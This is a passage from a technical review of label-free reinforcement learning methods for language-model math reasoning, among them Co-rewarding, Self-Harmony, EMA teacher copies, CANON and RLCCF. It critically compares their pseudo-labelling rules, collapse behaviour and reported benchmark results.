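In their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues credit cross-labelling with "the crucial gains". This is fair for MATH-500, where cross-labelling accounts for most of the improvement, although one percentage point there is only five questions. On GSM8K, nearly all the improvement comes from adding the second wording.

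### Collapse on DAPO-14k

Co-rewarding-I stayed stable throughout training on MATH. On DAPO-14k, the 14,109 English problems of the DAPO collection, it collapsed as majority voting did.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that MATH problems can be reworded in more varied ways. They had a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, score the original and reworded questions. Rewording changed sentence complexity by 9.1 percent on MATH and 4.2 percent on DAPO-14k, and vocabulary complexity by 4.8 and 2.0 percent. The richness of the background story changed by nearly the same amount on both, 4.9 and 4.7 percent.

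This is weak evidence, because the two collections also differ in difficulty. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer is right on only about a quarter of the DAPO-14k problems. Shafayat and colleagues also saw majority voting fail sooner on DAPO than on MATH, without any rewording. The DAPO-14k runs were also longer, at 300 to 330 steps compared with 170 to 220. Zhang and colleagues did not try rewording DAPO-14k more heavily or MATH more lightly, which would show whether variety is what matters.

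Whatever starts the collapse, cross-labelling can't reverse it once the policy boxes 0 after both wordings, because the two majorities then agree.

### The harmonic mean of two frequencies

Instead of exchanging two labels, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Harmony*, combine the two sets of answers into one. They train on the benchmark questions themselves, as in TTRL, and the policy does its own rewording. For most benchmarks it produces 16 ordinary rollouts and another 16 in which the prompt tells it to rewrite the problem and then solve its own version. Let $p_0(a)$ be the frequency of answer $a$ in the ordinary group and $p_1(a)$ its frequency in the rewording group. The pseudo-label is the answer with the highest harmonic mean,

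$$\frac{2\,p_0(a)\,p_1(a)}{p_0(a)+p_1(a)}$$

and rollouts in both groups earn their reward for matching it. The harmonic mean is never more than twice the smaller frequency, so an answer needs support under both wordings to win.

The policy rewrites and solves the problem in one response, so each of the 16 rollouts can contain a different rewording, and one bad rewrite affects only one vote. But the original problem stays in the prompt while the policy solves its own version, so the second view is less separate from the original than in Co-rewarding-I, where the policy sees only the rewording.

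The method assumes that the correct answer has about the same probability under any two wordings with the same meaning, while the probabilities of wrong answers vary. Wang and colleagues call this assumption view invariance. The following example satisfies it exactly.

| Answer | Original wording | Rewording | Sum | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer A | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.076 |
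| Correct answer | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.300 |
| Wrong answer B | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.039 |

Pooling the votes picks A, while the harmonic mean picks the correct answer. Separate majority votes would reinforce A under one wording and B under the other. Cross-labelling would also use two wrong labels, but they would seldom have an effect, because eight rollouts on the original wording have only a 15 percent chance of including B, and eight on the rewording have a 28 percent chance of including A.

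The rule works only if wrong answers lose most of their support under the new wording. If A had a frequency of 0.20 on the rewording instead of 0.04, its harmonic mean would be 0.309 and it would win, even though the correct answer is more frequent on the rewording. A wrong answer that leads under both wordings always wins, because the harmonic mean rises with each frequency. For example, a wrong answer at 0.50 and 0.45 has a harmonic mean of 0.47, so it beats a correct answer that stays at 0.30 under both wordings and has a harmonic mean of 0.30, even though that correct answer is as stable as the assumption requires.

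More sampling doesn't correct a wrong answer that the model favours. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares two authors with Self-Harmony, splits the error of a majority vote into chance variation from a limited number of rollouts and bias in the answer that the model would favour with unlimited rollouts. In general, nobody can identify this bias without outside supervision. A second wording can expose only the part of the bias that changes with the wording.

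### The theorem behind the rule

Wang and colleagues derive the harmonic mean from an objective in information theory. Let $X$ be the wording, chosen with equal probability, let $A$ be the policy's answer, and let $Z_a$ be 1 if that answer is $a$ and 0 otherwise. The objective is

$$J_\lambda(a) = I(Z_a;A) - \lambda\, I(Z_a;X)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The first term grows with the average frequency of $a$, as long as this average is below one half. The second is zero if $a$ is equally frequent under both wordings and grows as the frequencies move apart.

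The theorem has two further conditions. The two frequencies of any answer must add up to less than 1, and the winning answer's frequencies must not be too far apart. With $\lambda = 2$, the answer with the highest harmonic mean then maximises a second-order approximation of the objective. If $\bar p$ is the average of the two frequencies and $\delta$ is half their difference, the proof reduces the objective to

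$$\bar p - \frac{\delta^2}{\bar p} = \frac{2\,p_0\,p_1}{p_0+p_1}$$

so the harmonic mean is the average frequency minus a penalty for inconsistency. With $\lambda = 0$ there is no penalty and the same derivation gives pooled voting, while $\lambda = 1$ gives the geometric mean.

This result is about an objective and doesn't show that the chosen answer is correct. As Wang and colleagues note, the proof needs only two distributions of answers, so it would apply equally to two wordings that share a misconception. To reach the final formula, the proof also approximates the first term as $\bar p$ because both rise together, but this can change the ranking of answers once the penalty is subtracted. For example, an answer with a frequency of 0.10 under both wordings has a harmonic mean of 0.100, while one with frequencies of 0.35 and 0.05 has a harmonic mean of 0.088. The exact objective ranks the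 second answer higher, at 0.346 compared with 0.325 for the first.

Wang and colleagues divided MATH questions into four groups, by whether Qwen3-4B-Base was confident and whether it was right before training. Training with the harmonic mean, which approximates the full objective, led to higher accuracy than the full objective in every group. Where the model was right but not confident, for example, accuracy was 93.3 percent against 90.1 percent. The harmonic mean also beat pooled voting, the geometric mean and TTRL. The main argument for using it is therefore its experimental results.

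### How well the rule works

Wang and colleagues tested five models on six benchmarks and gave every method the same total number of rollouts. Self-Harmony came first in 28 of the 30 settings and second in the other two. Three of those first places were ties, and some others were very close, such as 59.04 percent against 59.03 for majority voting with Qwen3-8B-Base on AMC. Other differences were large. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached 55.4 percent with Self-Harmony and 46.4 with majority voting, and Qwen3-1.7B-Base reached 69.6 and 64.6.

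None of the Self-Harmony runs collapsed. Majority voting declined markedly after its peak in three settings, and the comparison uses its peak score for those settings. But these runs trained on small benchmarks, where collapse is less likely, so they don't show how the harmonic mean would perform on a collection like DAPO-14k, where Co-rewarding-I failed.

In the same comparison, Wang and colleagues, a separate group, tested Co-rewarding-I with one important change. They reworded the questions with models the same size as the policy instead of Qwen3-32B. Cross-labelling beat majority voting in 13 settings, tied in one and lost in 16. It won with all five models on GSM8K but lost with all five on GPQA. On GPQA, it lowered Qwen3-8B-Base's accuracy from 33.4 percent to 24.4 percent, about the same as guessing among four options, while majority voting raised it to 39.3 percent. Rewording may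 have disturbed the answer options, though Wang and colleagues don't investigate this.

Their ablation on MATH-500 also disagrees with Zhang and colleagues' about cross-labelling itself.

| How the label is chosen | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean | 78.5 | 79.8 |
| Each wording's own majority | 77.3 | 79.0 |
| Cross-labelling | 76.5 | 78.4 |

Here cross-labelling does slightly worse than letting each wording use its own vote. The two ablations differ in the training set, the model that does the rewording and whether the policy is still given the original question, so each result could be right for its own conditions. Both differences are only about a point, so it remains uncertain whether cross-labelling is better than just adding a second wording.

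The harmonic mean has some advantage even without training. With 32 rollouts on AMC, using it instead of majority vote to choose the final answer raised accuracy from 54.2 to 56.6 percent for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 54.2 to 57.8 percent for Qwen3-8B-Base. The set has 83 problems, so these gains amount to two and three more correct answers, respectively.

Wang and colleagues also report gains on questions that the untrained model gets confidently wrong, where gains would be most valuable. The pseudo-labels for these questions were right 79.7 percent of the time with the harmonic mean and 65.6 percent with majority voting. But in their tests without training, a majority vote over 32 rollouts from Qwen3-4B-Base already gets 75.8 percent of this group right. Most of these questions evidently do not have a stable wrong majority, so the result provides little information about questions that do,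 where both methods should fail.

When Wang and colleagues applied the harmonic mean and pooled voting to the same rollouts, the harmonic mean chose more accurate labels at first, but this advantage shrank to zero during training. They interpret this as a sign that the policy has stabilised. It also means the rule offers no extra protection late in training, when the policy gives nearly the same answers under both wordings.

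### Who does the rewording

Using Qwen3-32B to reword the questions gives the policy outside help. Qwen3-32B supplies no answers, but it has to understand a problem well enough to restate it, and a clearer restatement could make the problem easier for a smaller policy. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on MATH again with smaller models rewording the questions.

| Rewriter | Questions reworded | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
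|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 7,498 of 7,500 | 81.2 | 93.7 | 51.2 | 15.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7,477 | 79.2 | 92.7 | 51.5 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,060 | 78.2 | 87.4 | 49.3 | 12.8 |
| None (majority voting) | – | 79.8 | 89.8 | 49.1 | 15.8 |

They conclude that the method still works with a moderately weaker rewriter. That is true on GSM8K and AMC, but on MATH-500 the method no longer beats majority voting when Qwen3-8B is the rewriter. Even Qwen3-8B has had further training that the policy, a base model, has not. The smallest rewriter failed on nearly three quarters of the questions, which left much less data to train on, so its results reflect the size of the training set as well as the quality of the rewordings.

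Self-Harmony avoids outside help by training the policy to reword. A rollout from the rewording group earns

$$R = (1 - w_f F)(1 - w_d D)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{answer} = \text{pseudo-label}]$$

where $F$ penalises a response that breaks the required format and $D$ penalises a rewording that adds too little variety. The weights $w_f$ and $w_d$ are usually 0.1. Variety here means the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, between the answers to the two wordings. (The description of the formula equates $D$ with this divergence, which would punish variety. Since the rest of the paper describes variety as desirable, $D$ presumably falls as the divergence rises.)

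The easiest way to make the answers diverge is to change the problem. The last factor discourages this because a changed problem rarely leads to the pseudo-label, and the whole reward is zero when it doesn't. The two penalties have modest effects. Removing the variety term lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 78.5 to 78.2 percent for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 79.8 to 78.9 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model. Removing the format term lowered it to 78.4 and 77.5 percent, respectively.

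### How far to change a question

If a rewording is too close to the original, the policy makes the same mistakes on both and the second vote adds nothing, but a rewording that is too different may change the problem. Even a faithful rewording can change the difficulty. In the problem about the two pipes, the policy first has to work out the equation that the original states outright. It may then give the correct answer less often, even though the answer is the same, and view invariance fails.

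Self-Harmony prompts the model to make large changes to the question. The prompt lists eight strategies, such as moving the problem to another field, adding irrelevant details or telling it from the point of view of one of its elements, and includes an instruction not to copy five or more consecutive words. One successful rewrite turns a question about the maximum of |1 + z| + |1 − z + z²| into a story about an elf combining two healing spells.

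At the other extreme, a program can reorder the options of a multiple-choice question without changing the correct choice. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) rewards a model for choosing the same option, identified by its content rather than its letter, when the order changes. The reordered question is a reliable second view, but it reveals only mistakes that depend on the order. The method also rewards correct answers, so it still needs an answer key.

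Other methods change what has to agree. Free-text answers rarely match exactly, so *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) rewards each response for its average similarity to the responses to other paraphrases of the same query. *CC-LEARN* (2025) trains for consistent reasoning across groups of similar questions that share a reasoning path, not just paraphrases. *TTVS* (2026) labels every variant of a question with the majority answer to the original, without checking it against the answers to the variants. If the majority answer is wrong, every variant gets a wrong label.

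### Catching a rewording that changes the answer

Some rewordings change the answer. One problem in *Self-Harmony* is to find the minimum of (a + b + c + d)(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d) for positive a, b, c and d. The answer is 16, but a rewrite replaces the expression with S(1/S), where S is a sum of positive numbers, and this always equals 1. A rewrite of another problem, a multiple-choice question about matrices in quantum mechanics, turns it into a scene from a play and drops the answer options.

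To estimate how often this happens, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet solve grade-school math problems from GSM8K and the trained policy's rewordings of them. GPT-4o solved 98.4 percent of the originals but 87.3 percent of the rewordings, and Claude 4 Sonnet solved 99.2 and 87.9 percent. Each model gave the same answer to both versions about 89 percent of the time, which Wang and colleagues regard as strong agreement. But both models solved nearly all the originals, so most of the disagreements must come from the rewordings. Roughly one in nine rewordings changed the answer or made the problem much harder to solve.

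A bad rewording affects each method differently. In Co-rewarding-I, the answer to the changed problem becomes the label for the original question. Often no rollout on the original question matches that label, so the policy learns nothing from the original wording. But Qwen3-32B rewrites each question only once, so a bad version recurs on every pass through the data. The harmonic mean is more fragile if all the reworded rollouts depend on one rewrite. Suppose 14 of 16 ordinary rollouts give the correct answer, but none of the 16 rollouts on a broken rewrite do. The correct answer then scores zero and loses to any wrong answer with one vote in each group. If each rollout makes its own rewrite and one in nine is broken, the correct answer loses only about a ninth of its votes among the reworded rollouts.

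Wang and colleagues also varied the size of the rewriter, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on MATH questions where the policy's majority answer was already correct and had more than half the votes. Training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on these questions from 84.0 percent to 96.5 percent with the smallest rewriter and to 98.4 percent with the largest. Poor rewordings therefore do little harm when the policy already favours the right answer. The test leaves out questions where the policy doesn't favour the right answer, which are the ones the second wording is meant to help with.

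One safeguard is to have another model compare the two versions. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trains a model to write paraphrases for testing factual consistency, and uses DeepSeek-V3 to judge whether each paraphrase keeps the meaning of the question. Paraphrases that fail get no reward, while those that pass can earn a further reward for differing from one another. The same check could screen rewordings before label-free training. Comparing two problems is usually easier than solving them, so the judge might not need to know the answer, but training would again rely on outside help.

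*Timbre* (2026), a method for models that also process images, gives each view an adjustable weight instead. The weight sets the penalty for the combined answer disagreeing with that view, and it changes during training as the model's confidence shifts. This needs no judge and could reduce the influence of a bad rewording. However, it would work only to the extent that the model's confidence reflects the quality of the view, and a model can be confident about a wrong answer under both wordings.

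## Taking labels from a slowly updated copy of the model

Co-rewarding-I, which collapsed on DAPO-14k, uses the same weights to answer both wordings of a question. A teacher copy has its own weights, so updating the policy changes the teacher's answers slightly or not at all, and the policy can't quickly change the labels it trains on.

The idea comes from image recognition. In *Mean teachers are better role models*, Tarvainen and Valpola (2017) trained a classifier on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. On the unlabelled images, it learned to match the predictions of a second network, whose weights were a running average of the classifier's own earlier weights. BYOL (*Bootstrap your own latent*, Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) and DINO (*Emerging properties in self-supervised vision transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) use no labels. A network sees one crop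 or distortion of an image and learns to predict its slow copy's output for another crop or distortion of the same image. The slow copy provides a target that barely changes from one step to the next but improves as the network does. In both methods, the network could match its slow copy by giving the same useless output for every image, much as a policy can box 0 after every question. A slow copy doesn't rule this out, so both methods have further safeguards. BYOL gives the fast network an extra prediction module, and DINO adjusts the slow copy's outputs so that they don't settle on one category.

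### How Co-rewarding-II works

In Co-rewarding-II, Zhang and colleagues also use the reference model from GRPO's KL penalty as the teacher, so they don't need another network. The teacher starts as an exact copy of the policy. Each training step takes 128 questions and goes as follows:

1. The policy produces eight rollouts on each question.
2. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the policy's.
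3. The teacher produces its own eight rollouts on each question, and its majority answer becomes the pseudo-label.
4. The policy's rollouts earn 1 if they match the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.
5. GRPO updates the policy. The teacher changes only through step 2.

This takes twice as many rollouts as majority voting, though the policy trains on only half of them.

Suppose the policy has begun to box 0 on the continued fraction problem, whose correct answer is 142. Five of its eight rollouts box 0 and three box 142. Under majority voting, each 0 gets an advantage of +0.77 and each 142 gets −1.29, so training makes the wrong answer more common. If most of the teacher's rollouts still box 142, the label is 142, and each 142 gets +1.29 while each 0 gets −0.77. This correction has to happen before all eight of the policy's rollouts box 0. After that, their rewards are equal, every advantage is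 zero, and only the KL penalty still pulls the policy back.

A slow teacher can also hold back progress. If six of the policy's eight rollouts reach the correct answer, 142, but the teacher's majority still stops at the numerator, 109, the six correct rollouts get −0.58 and the two with 109 get +1.73. The teacher therefore has to follow the policy quickly enough to pick up its improvements but slowly enough not to pick up its faults.

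### How far the teacher follows

The teacher's weights $\tilde\theta$ are an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's weights $\theta$. At step $k$,

$$\tilde\theta_k = \alpha_k\,\tilde\theta_{k-1} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\theta_k$$

With $\alpha_k = 0.99$, the new teacher is 99 percent old teacher and 1 percent current policy. Zhang and colleagues raise $\alpha$ from 0.99 to 0.9999 over the run, so the teacher follows the policy fastest at the start. They print the schedule for a run of $K$ steps as

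$$\alpha_k = 1 - \frac{\alpha_{\text{end}}-\alpha_{\text{start}}}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi k}{K}\right)$$

This formula gives values from 0.9901 to 1, so the teacher would stop updating at the last step. Replacing the leading 1 with $\alpha_{\text{end}}$ gives the intended range. The difference is small, and with either version the teacher moves about 0.5 percent of the way toward the policy per step on average.

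After 300 steps, roughly the length of a run on DAPO-14k, the starting model makes up about 22 percent of the teacher (23 percent with the printed formula). Policies from the first 150 steps make up 53 percent, those from the next 100 steps 23 percent, and those from the last 50 less than 2 percent. If the policy's weights moved in a straight line at a steady pace, the final teacher would roughly match the policy at step 90. On MATH, where runs are shorter, the starting model makes up 33 to 42 percent of the final teacher.

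These figures assume one teacher update per training step, as the formula implies. The paper's pseudocode puts the update inside the loop over the questions in a batch. That would mean 128 updates per step, so the teacher would move 72 percent of the way to the policy in the first step and would hardly lag behind it. The pseudocode also puts the policy's own update inside this loop, so the placement of the teacher update is probably loose notation.

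The teacher barely changes by the end of the run, so a policy that went wrong in the last 50 steps would have little effect on its own labels. If the same schedule were stretched over 1,000 steps, the starting model's share of the teacher would fall below 1 percent, and the teacher would have far more time to pick up the policy's faults. Stability over 300 steps therefore doesn't show that a longer run would be stable.

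### Results on DAPO-14k

Co-rewarding-II stayed stable on DAPO-14k, unlike majority voting and Co-rewarding-I. The table shows percent accuracy after training on this dataset for each source of labels.

| Policy | Source of labels | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Majority vote | 78.6 | 91.7 | 50.0 | 11.3 |
| | Frozen teacher | 78.0 | 88.4 | 51.7 | 15.9 |
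| | EMA teacher (Co-rewarding-II) | 80.6 | 94.0 | 54.4 | 16.4 |
| | EMA teacher and rewording (Co-rewarding-III) | 81.6 | 92.3 | 53.8 | 17.7 |
| | Answer key | 86.6 | 87.2 | 61.8 | 24.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Majority vote | 73.4 | 64.1 | 40.8 | 9.2 |
| | EMA teacher | 77.8 | 91.9 | 48.5 | 14.3 |
| | EMA teacher and rewording | 79.2 | 90.5 | 49.0 | 15.1 |
| | Answer key | 83.6 | 85.1 | 52.9 | 20.6 |
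| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Majority vote | 42.8 | 71.0 | 17.6 | 8.7 |
| | Frozen teacher | 45.0 | 76.7 | 17.9 | 8.0 |
| | EMA teacher | 49.8 | 78.6 | 19.7 | 8.0 |
| | EMA teacher and rewording | 48.6 | 77.0 | 21.8 | 8.1 |
| | Answer key | 49.4 | 78.2 | 25.9 | 9.2 |

The EMA teacher beats majority voting in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The largest gap, 28 points on GSM8K for Qwen3-4B-Base, is probably due to how early majority voting failed, since the same model did about as well with majority voting as with the EMA teacher when trained on MATH.

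All three models also score higher on GSM8K when trained with the EMA teacher than with the answer key. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these grade-school problems are easy enough for a model to improve on without labels. That could explain equal scores, but not why correct labels give lower ones. Qwen3-8B-Base scores higher on GSM8K even with majority voting than with the answer key, so this benchmark evidently measures something besides the quality of the labels. On AMC, the answer key leads the EMA teacher by 4 to 7 points.

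The EMA teacher doesn't always produce the highest score. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B-Base reached 82.0 percent with the self-certainty reward and 80.6 percent with the EMA teacher. But the self-certainty run later collapsed, and stopping it in time to keep that score would require gold labels.

The teacher copy helps less on easier data. When the six models from the earlier comparison were trained on MATH, it beat majority voting by an average of 0.9 points on both MATH-500 and GSM8K, but three of the six did slightly worse with it on GSM8K. Rewording (Co-rewarding-I) scored higher than the teacher copy (Co-rewarding-II) on both benchmarks with all six models. Both methods were stable on MATH, though, and the teacher copy gave better results on data where rewording failed.

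Zhang and colleagues also trained two models directly on the 83 AMC problems, without the answers. Single answers were less accurate with the teacher copy than with majority voting, at 49.3 against 51.4 percent for Qwen3-8B-Base and 41.6 against 44.4 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. But with 64 attempts per problem, Qwen3-8B-Base solved 76 of the 83 problems at least once with the teacher copy, against 71 with majority voting, and Qwen2.5-7B solved 73 against 71. This may be because labels from a slow teacher concentrate the policy's answers less. On such a small set, where majority voting seldom collapses, that lowers accuracy somewhat but keeps more of the rarer correct answers.

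### Freezing the teacher

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 freezes the teacher, and setting it to 0 makes the teacher identical to the current policy. The latter amounts to majority voting with a second set of rollouts for the vote. Zhang and colleagues compared a frozen teacher with the EMA teacher, using two models and two training sets. The EMA teacher did better on 15 of 16 mathematics scores and tied on the other. With Qwen3-8B-Base on DAPO-14k, for example, GSM8K accuracy was 94.0 percent with the EMA teacher and 88.4 percent with the frozen one.

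A frozen teacher keeps making the mistakes of the untrained model. For Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO-14k, its labels stay at their initial accuracy of about 25%, while an updated teacher's labels improve along with the policy. Still, the frozen teacher led to higher scores than majority voting on three of four benchmarks with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and on AMC and AIME 2024 with Qwen3-8B-Base. The comparison shows that some updating helps, but it doesn't show that this schedule is the best one, because Zhang and colleagues report no results for other update speeds between the extremes.

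### Adding reworded questions

Co-rewarding-III combines the teacher copy with the cross-labelling of Co-rewarding-I. The policy and the teacher each produce eight rollouts on the original question and eight on the rewording. The teacher's majority answer to the rewording labels the policy's rollouts on the original, and its majority answer to the original labels the policy's rollouts on the rewording. Each label therefore comes from different weights and a different wording than the rollouts it is applied to. This takes 32 rollouts per question, compared with 8 for majority voting.

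Zhang and colleagues report that Co-rewarding-III achieves an average relative gain of 1.7 percent over Co-rewarding-II. On the four mathematics benchmarks, most of the gain comes from models trained on MATH, which score 0.8 points higher on average with Co-rewarding-III. For models trained on DAPO-14k, the average difference is less than 0.1 points. All three of these models score higher on AIME 2024 with Co-rewarding-III but lower on GSM8K, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct also scores 1.2 points lower on MATH-500.

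Rewording again helps more on MATH than on DAPO-14k, even when a teacher stabilises the training. This would fit Zhang and colleagues' guess that MATH problems allow more varied rewordings. For a hard collection, the results give little reason to run the extra rollouts.

### A frozen teacher that sees a solution

A frozen teacher can also be given information that the policy doesn't have. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) give it a worked solution. Their method, CANON, samples 32 rollouts per question and takes a majority vote on the answer. It then selects the rollout with the highest average token probability under the model among those that reached the majority answer. This rollout is added to the frozen copy's prompt, labelled as a correct solution.

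The teacher then computes next-token probabilities at every position in the policy's rollouts. The policy, which sees only the question, learns to match them by minimizing the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions. There is no reward for the final answer, so the policy learns from every token, including those in rollouts that disagreed with the majority answer. Leaving out those rollouts lowered accuracy on AMC by 3.5 points.

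Training Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on the AMC questions took about a dozen updates and 1.2 GPU-hours, and raised its accuracy from 66.0 to 76.5 percent. TTRL, the majority-vote method, reached 70.3 percent in 8.1 GPU-hours. Most of the benefit came from the reasoning in the solution shown to the teacher. Accuracy rose to only 69.5 percent when the teacher saw just the majority's final answer, and showing it a solution to a different problem helped about as much.

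Gkountouras and colleagues also tried a live teacher, which shares its weights with the policy at every step. On 390 problems from another collection, accuracy was 72.1 percent with the frozen teacher and 0.0 percent with the live one. Within five steps of training with the live teacher, the loss reached zero and every response ran to the length limit without giving an answer. When the weights are shared, the two distributions are identical whenever the model's predictions don't depend on the solution in the prompt. This was presumably the same kind of collapse as BYOL's constant output.

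Refreshing the frozen teacher did little to improve accuracy. A second round, with a new snapshot and new rollouts, raised accuracy on AMC from 76.5 to 77.4 percent, and a third lowered it to 76.4. With a larger set of training questions, a second round lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 41.7 to 38.8 percent. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the frozen-teacher test in Co-rewarding-II, because a policy stays close to its snapshot over a dozen updates but can move far from it over 300.

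The solution in the prompt still comes from the model's own most common answer. Across 1,493 results for individual questions, accuracy rose by 21.5 points where that answer was right but had less than half the votes. It fell by 3.0 points where the answer was wrong and had at least half the votes. Only 41 results were in this second group, but a teacher that reads a wrong solution labelled as correct has little chance of noticing the mistake.

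### Copies that only limit drift

A slow copy can also stabilise training without providing any labels. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) keeps the usual reward for correct answers and changes only the KL penalty, which ordinarily pulls the policy towards a fixed reference model, or *anchor*. It replaces the fixed anchor with an EMA of the policy, so the anchor slowly follows the policy during training.

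A fixed anchor limits how far the policy can go, while a moving one limits how fast it goes. Zhang and Ba derive this from a simplified model of training. Take one direction in weight space, and let $h$ be the push from the reward at each step, $c$ the strength of the pull towards the anchor, and $\eta$ the share of its old weights that the anchor keeps. If $h$ and $c$ hardly change, the distance $\delta$ between policy and anchor follows

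$$\delta_{t+1} = (\eta - c)\,\delta_t + h$$

It settles at $h/(1-\eta+c)$, provided that $c$ is less than $1+\eta$. The policy then keeps moving by

$$\frac{h\,(1-\eta)}{1-\eta+c}$$

per step. With a fixed anchor, $\eta$ is 1 and the movement stops. With $\eta = 0.995$ and $c = 0.005$, the policy continues at half the speed it would have without a penalty.

The moving anchor and a more precise estimate of the KL divergence together raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, from 50.8 to 53.9 percent. They also raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model that could use a search engine from 29.7 to 45.8 percent on the question set HotpotQA. These figures don't show how much the moving anchor contributed on its own, and they come from training with correct answers. An anchor doesn't evaluate answers, so if the reward favoured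 a boxed 0, a moving anchor would slow the policy's drift towards 0 but would then move towards that answer too.

*LoopRPT* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares an EMA teacher with a fixed teacher and with no teacher in looped language models, which can pass their internal state through the same layers several times before predicting the next token. The model earns more reward for giving the actual next token in the text a higher probability and for using fewer passes. The correct answers come from the text, while the teacher supplies a baseline that is subtracted from the reward and anchors a KL penalty.

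Without the baseline and the penalty, the model learned to stop after too few passes, and its accuracy collapsed. A fixed teacher prevented this, but an EMA teacher with $\alpha = 0.995$ gave better results. Tang and colleagues argue that a fixed teacher ties the model to its initial ability, while a moving one raises the baseline as the model improves.

Their formulas don't support the part of this argument about the baseline. For a given token, the baseline is the same however many passes the model makes. The method then normalises the rewards for that token, as GRPO does within a group, so subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change the normalised values. The KL penalty is therefore probably why training without a teacher failed. If so, the comparison shows that a moving anchor helps, but it provides no direct evidence about how fast a teacher that supplies labels should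 move.

In Co-rewarding-II, the same copy supplies the labels and anchors the KL penalty, so freezing it changes both. Some of the EMA teacher's advantage could therefore come from the looser anchor instead of better labels. Zhang and colleagues credit the labels, and two facts support this explanation: label accuracy rose, and the KL penalty is weak, with a coefficient of 0.001. They don't report a run that takes labels from an EMA teacher but keeps the original model as the anchor, which would separate the two effects.

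## Taking labels from other models or from differently prompted copies

A teacher copy starts with all of the policy's mistakes, including any wrong answer that the policy consistently prefers. Wang and colleagues' method only makes training more cautious where a few extra rollouts could change the vote, and does not try to correct this kind of bias. A model from another developer, trained on different data, may not share the bias.

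The model that supplies the labels may also be better at mathematics than the policy trained on them, which makes results in this area hard to interpret. If a policy improves on another model's labels, one explanation is agreement, because the two models fail on different questions and an answer they share is more likely to be right than an answer from either one. The other explanation is *distillation*, in which a weaker model learns from a stronger one. Distillation is useful, but it can't help a developer whose best model has no stronger model to learn from.

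If agreement explains the gains, models of equal strength should all improve, and the group's labels should work better than those of its best member. Distillation should instead help the weaker models, while the strongest gains little or even gets worse, and better labellers should produce larger gains.

### Four models and one vote

Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd*, train four models from different developers on a shared vote. The models have 7 to 9 billion parameters each. The method, RLCCF (Reinforcement Learning from Coevolutionary Collective Feedback), repeats these steps:

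1. Each model produces 16 rollouts on the question.
2. A program computes each model's *self-consistency*, the share of its rollouts that give its own most frequent answer.
3. Every rollout casts a vote, weighted by the self-consistency of the model that produced it. The answer with the highest total becomes the pseudo-label for all four models.
4. Each model trains with GRPO on its own 16 rollouts, which earn 1 for matching the pseudo-label.

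If $SC_n$ is the self-consistency of model $n$ and $c_n(a)$ is the number of its rollouts that give answer $a$, the pseudo-label is

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{n=1}^{4} SC_n\, c_n(a)$$

On the continued fraction, suppose one model boxes the correct answer, 142, in 14 of its 16 rollouts. Each of the other three boxes 109 six times, 142 once, and various other answers in the rest. A plain count picks 109, by 18 votes to 17. With the weights, 142 wins by 13.4 to 6.8, because the first model's votes count 0.875 each and the others' only 0.375. The single correct rollout from each of the other three models then gets an advantage of +3.87.

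If the confident model had boxed 109 and the others had leaned towards 142, the same weights would have chosen 109. The method therefore depends on confidence tracking accuracy. As evidence that it does, Yuan and colleagues report correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between self-consistency and accuracy on MATH-500 for the four models, but these show only that each model is more often right where it is more consistent. The vote compares different models on the same question, where an overconfident model can outvote a more accurate but less consistent one. Training also makes the models more consistent whether or not they are right, and as all the weights approach 1, the formula reduces to a plain count of votes.

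The training set had only 700 MATH problems, and training made three passes over it, or about 260 steps. For comparison, Yuan and colleagues trained each model separately with TTRL, using 64 of its own rollouts for the vote and 16 for the update. Both methods count 64 votes per label, but training all four models takes 64 rollouts per question with RLCCF and 256 with TTRL. The table gives average accuracy in percent on MATH-500, AMC, AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench.

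| Model | Before training | TTRL | Shared vote, unweighted | Shared vote, weighted (RLCCF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.92 | 40.31 | 39.74 | 40.60 |
| InternLM3-8B-Instruct | 34.51 | 39.65 | 39.54 | 39.80 |
| GLM-4-9B | 32.99 | 36.96 | 37.44 | 38.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.68 | 24.00 | 25.09 | 25.51 |
| Vote of all four | 48.70 | 48.06 | 49.61 | 50.90 |

For single models, RLCCF's lead over TTRL is 0.29 points for Qwen, 0.15 for InternLM and about 1.5 for each of the other two. The unweighted column is more informative. There, the two models that do best on their own labels do slightly worse on the shared ones, while the two weaker models do better, as we would expect from distillation. Adding the weights turns the two small losses into small gains. This is some evidence that agreement helps, but differences of a few tenths of a point are too small to be conclusive.

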